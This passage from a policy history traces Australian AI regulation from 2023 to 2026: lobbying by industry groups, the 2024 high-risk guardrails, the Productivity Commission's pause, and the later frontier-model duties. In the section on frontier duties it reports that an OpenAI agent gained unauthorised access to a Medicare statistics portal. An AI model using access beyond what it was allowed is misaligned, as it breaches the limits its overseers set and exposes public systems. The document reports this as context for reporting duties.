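Lobbying by other groups is better documented. Emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) released under freedom of information law show that the Tech Council was in regular contact with Husic's office in October 2023. The Tech Council and the Business Council held a breakfast briefing on AI for parliamentarians in Canberra, where Google, Atlassian and other companies were due to speak. Afterwards, a Tech Council employee sent the office the text of a newspaper opinion piece written with five other business and professional groups, which did not include DIGI.

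The six groups asked for an economic plan for AI and a government-wide regulatory strategy. They also supported reforming existing laws, including laws on privacy, liability and administrative decisions, and offered to help find other gaps. Three months later the government said it would reform existing laws and consider an AI investment plan. This match is closer than any known for DIGI, but it does not prove influence. Another Tech Council employee, writing to officials about the breakfast, suspected that one of them had "heard a lot of it before". The release consists of Tech Council correspondence, so DIGI's absence from it does not show that DIGI had no contact with the minister.

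*Australia*, part of the Dutch research organisation SOMO's series on technology lobbying, argues more broadly that companies gained influence by repeating the same economic message through many industry bodies, including DIGI. Its evidence on AI mostly concerns the later dispute over the guardrails. SOMO notes that in that dispute DIGI cited Microsoft-funded research estimating that AI could add $170 billion to $600 billion a year to Australia's GDP by 2030. But the department had used the same range in its June 2024 submission, before it published the proposal DIGI was answering, and had credited it to a 2019 report by the consultancy McKinsey.

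## From proposed guardrails to frontier AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

On 5 September 2024 the government published the voluntary AI safety standard it had promised in January, together with a proposal to make nearly the same practices compulsory for high-risk AI. It shelved the compulsory version in late 2025. By the end of 2026 it was planning binding duties again, but for a much smaller group of companies.

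### The guardrails proposed in 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) starts from the conclusion that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The department pointed out that Australia had rules on how companies develop gene and nuclear technology but few on how they develop AI. The comparison suits a frontier model better than a tool that sorts résumés. But the department's main point was that duties should fall on whoever could prevent a harm before anyone encountered the product.

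An AI system could count as high-risk in two ways. The first depended on its intended and foreseeable uses. A company would consider possible harm to people's rights, their health and safety, their legal position, groups and cultures, and the wider economy, society and environment, and then how severe and widespread that harm might be. A hiring tool would very probably have qualified, since it can deny people work on discriminatory grounds. The second covered general-purpose models however customers used them, an idea the government had raised in January. This could also have included small models that pose little danger.

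The ten proposed guardrails applied to both developers and deployers. A company would have had to:

- publish who was accountable for its AI and how it would comply
- run a process for finding and reducing risks
- protect its systems and check the quality and origin of its data
- test a system before release and monitor it afterwards
- keep it under meaningful human control
- tell people when they were dealing with AI or its decisions
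- give people affected a way to challenge the outcome
- share information with other companies in the supply chain
- keep records that outsiders could check
- pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it met the other nine

The voluntary standard kept the first nine proposed guardrails in much the same form and replaced the tenth with a commitment to consult the people a system affects. The department said that following the standard would help businesses prepare for future regulation. This gave careful companies a reason to start early, but they would bear most of the cost of preparing for a law that might never pass, while competitors who ignored the standard paid nothing.

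The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding. The table applies each to the hiring tool.

| Option | How the guardrails would become law | Effect on a hiring tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | Parliament adds them to existing laws, one field at a time | No new duties until Parliament amends discrimination or employment law | Slow, with possible gaps and inconsistencies |
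| Framework | A new Act defines the terms and duties, and amendments apply them through existing laws | Same duties as other high-risk tools, under an existing regulator | Reaches no further than the laws that Parliament amends |
| Whole-of-economy | A new AI Act imposes them directly | Direct duties on the vendor and employer | May duplicate existing duties |

The first option was closest to what industry groups had asked for in 2023, and the second resembled the AI Act that the Human Technology Institute had proposed. But all three options would have included the same ten guardrails.

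The department again used international interoperability to argue for regulation. It said the guardrails would bring Australia closer to the EU and to the approaches Canada and the United Kingdom were proposing, reduce the burden on exporters, and attract foreign investment. That was a fair reading in September 2024, but it relied partly on plans other governments had not yet carried out, and Canada's bill lapsed four months later.

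Unlike industry bodies that wanted the government to slow down, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA 2024) urged it to adopt the guardrails "swiftly" and aim to implement them before the next election. Its support is not surprising, since it had taken part in the temporary expert group that advised on the proposal. The corporate regulator, ASIC, also supported ex-ante measures in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), and was particularly concerned about risks that arise while a company is developing a system. ASIC enforces technology-neutral law against financial firms and so had practical experience of that law's limits.

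DIGI also responded to the proposal, citing the research on AI's economic value that SOMO later criticised. DIGI's preference among the three options, if any, and its view of the individual guardrails are unknown.

### The Senate committee's call for an AI Act

In November 2024 a Senate select committee on adopting AI chose the third option, recommending a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the whole economy. The law would define high risk through principles and list particular uses and general-purpose models as examples. The list gives companies more certainty than principles alone, while the principles can cover uses the list doesn't anticipate.

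*Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the Australian parliamentary committee's report, repeated three examples from the 2023 discussion paper: AI that disadvantaged minority groups when predicting reoffending, favoured students at better-performing schools, and put men ahead of women in recruitment. All three concern how organisations use AI, and most of those organisations would be far from the frontier of AI development.

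DIGI also made a submission to this inquiry, listed as number 155 of 245 in the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*. The senators put follow-up questions to individual companies, and the same list includes written answers from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft but none from DIGI. On AI, the large companies evidently spoke for themselves at least as much as through their association.

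### The case for a pause

The next major advice to the government was instead to pause the mandatory guardrails. It came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, which had been asked to find ways of raising productivity through data and digital technology. The Commission made the recommendation in August 2025, in the interim report of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025).

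The Commission argued that existing law already covers many harms from AI, such as fraud and discrimination, so governments should first review that law for gaps. They should try to close any gaps with technology-neutral amendments, and write rules specifically for AI only if that fails. The guardrails would have skipped the review and the amendments, and the Commission feared that they would discourage businesses from adopting a technology it expected to add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade.

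This argument is stronger than simply claiming that existing law is enough, because it allows that a review might show otherwise. Its weakness is that it sets no deadline. The Communications Alliance asked for a gap analysis in July 2023, and two years later the Commission was still asking governments to complete theirs. A pause that lasts until the reviews are finished could last a very long time, and people harmed in the meantime would have only existing remedies.

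The Commission used copyright as its case study for adapting existing law and raised the idea of an exception for text and data mining, which Google had asked the government to consider in 2023. Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025) notes an awkward contrast with responses to the Attorney-General's Department, which had asked about AI and copyright transparency in October 2024. Creative, broadcasting and technology respondents had generally preferred economy-wide transparency rules to new ones in copyright law. Industry support for existing law evidently depended on which law was involved. The government ruled out the mining exception in October 2025.

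The Gradient Institute (2025) objected that the Commission was applying ordinary principles of governance to an extraordinary technology. It thought the approach could work well for some forms of AI but not for advanced AI, because nobody can be sure how these models' capabilities will develop and they have so many uses. The objection is strongest against the first step of the Commission's method, a review of existing law, because reviewers can only look for gaps in dealing with harms they can foresee. It is much weaker for hiring tools and credit checks, whose likely harms are well known.

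### What DIGI said in 2025

DIGI made a submission to the Commission's inquiry on 20 June 2025, according to its list of recent submissions. The submission's position on AI is unknown, but two other documents from that year give some idea of DIGI's general approach.

In a June media release that mentioned the inquiry, DIGI (2025) publicised research it had commissioned from Oxford Economics. The consultancy estimated that free and low-cost digital tools gave Australian households a consumer surplus of $82 billion a year, or $7,836 each. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay. DIGI's Sunita Bose said policy should tackle problems such as safety and privacy without taking away what people gain from these services.

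The $82 billion figure is poor evidence about regulation because it is the total value of services such as search engines and email, which no plausible AI law would have abolished. Judging a particular rule requires knowing how much of that value it would destroy or protect, which the figure doesn't measure. The total also includes $14 billion from online banking and e-health, which are not the main business of DIGI's members.

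In a cyber security submission to the Department of Home Affairs on 5 September, DIGI (2025) said it had supported more mandatory cyber security obligations in the Privacy Act, provided they were clear and did not duplicate others. It supported three security requirements for smart devices that Australia had already made compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords. It also wanted globally interoperable standards to reduce compliance costs, and encouraged "continued Australian leadership in international forums".

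DIGI did not apply any of this to AI, so the submission is not evidence of support for the guardrails. But it does show that DIGI could accept binding, preventive duties when they were part of an existing law and matched those of other countries. DIGI also complained that the government had still not set out the scope or timing of its remaining privacy reforms, which left businesses uncertain. That complaint is hard to reconcile with a general preference for delay.

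### The National AI Plan

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the ten guardrails as a single binding scheme and relied for the time being on existing laws and regulators, with voluntary guidance for businesses. In the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed" and said every organisation developing or using AI was responsible for responding to its harms. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to study advanced models.

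The government published the plan before the Productivity Commission completed its final report on 10 December. The plan was closer to what DIGI reportedly argued in 2023 than any other position the government had taken since the consultation.

The Australian Government replied to the Senate committee in March 2026, sixteen months after the committee called for a dedicated law. It stressed coordination across government portfolios and said its international work would support "interoperability for Australian industry". No bill for an economy-wide AI Act followed.

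DIGI's only known statement that year to mention AI was about culture. In June, it wrote to the Office of the Arts that AI was changing how people produce, distribute and find creative work, and asked the government to "preserve flexibility for innovation" as AI-based discovery tools developed. It opposed quotas for Australian content and rules forcing services to display it prominently, arguing that regulation designed for broadcasters does not suit services that respond to each user's searches and choices.

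This differs from the argument attributed to DIGI in 2023, that existing rules could deal with a new technology. DIGI was now arguing that a model of regulation from an older technology could not be carried over to a newer one. Both arguments can be true, because broadcasting quotas are tied to a particular technology in a way that consumer law is not. In practice, both would mean fewer new obligations for DIGI's members.

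### The return to binding rules

The government changed direction in July 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national AI standards, and on 15 July the government established an office to design and legislate them, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The law firm White & Case concluded in its *Australian AI Update* that the government now believed AI "requires purpose-built regulation".

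The new standards had a different purpose from the 2024 guardrails. They began with energy and water requirements for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. A consultation paper followed in September, proposing rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (International Business Times, 2026) describes the consultation as mainly about infrastructure, including the effect of data centres on the electricity grid.

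The government addressed everyday uses of AI separately. On 20 July it released a list of consumer safety priorities, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) summarises. According to the Attorney-General's Department, they include a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety from the start, further privacy reform, talks with employers and unions on AI at work, and possible changes to consumer law on practices such as surveillance pricing, where a retailer uses data about shoppers to set prices. Different ministers lead different parts. This is close to what the Productivity Commission had recommended, although the duty of care would be a substantial new obligation that applies before any harm occurs.

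### Duties for frontier developers

In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It had already decided in July to legislate mandatory standards. The incident explains much of what the government added to those standards on 10 November, when Albanese announced safety and security duties for frontier AI companies.

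These companies would have to assess risks, maintain security controls while developing and running their models, allow third parties to evaluate them, and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). They would also have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions (Sugue, 2026, *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI*). A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke the rules, refused independent checks or failed to notify the government quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models.

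The duty to report is the one most directly connected to the incident, where voluntary disclosure had evidently been too slow. Albanese said the incident's direct effects had been minor, but a three-month delay in a more serious case could leave other systems exposed without the government knowing.

The incident also tested the claim that existing law could handle AI. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. Some Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review by government agencies. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Computer access offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which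 is difficult to establish when the software chose the action. If existing offences did not cover the incident, that would be a clear gap in the law, but Parliament could close it by amending the criminal code, without an AI Act.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, objected that the plan did not address the people who would have to carry it out. It wanted clear skill requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. This is a practical concern for any independent evaluation system, because the frontier companies employ many of the people best able to test their models.

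The German business software company SAP welcomed the announcement but said Australia had to be clear about which AI it was regulating. It argued that the debate about frontier models had overshadowed the AI that businesses and government agencies already use. DIGI is not known to have responded publicly to the plan, though the duties would probably apply to some of its members, including Google.

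### Who the duties would cover

The November duties cover companies "developing and operating frontier AI models" (Telecompaper, *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*), not everyone who uses AI in a high-risk setting. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The definition still needs a technical threshold, which will have to change as models improve.

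These duties therefore do not cover most of the systems that respondents argued about in 2023. Neither the vendor of a simple hiring tool nor the employer using it would have to test it for bias. If the tool ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to evaluate the model for safety and security, but that evaluation would not show whether one employer's software was rejecting older applicants.

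A change to privacy law will help those applicants slightly. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they have arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely notes that a decision is not exempt just because a human reviews the output. An applicant could then find out that software had helped to reject her, but not how it had treated everyone else.

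Wider duties may come from the draft privacy and digital duty of care bills, which the government had released by late November. The frontier duties are still only planned. The government set no date for introducing the bill when it announced them, though Neely reported on 25 November that it intended to legislate the national standards in early 2027.
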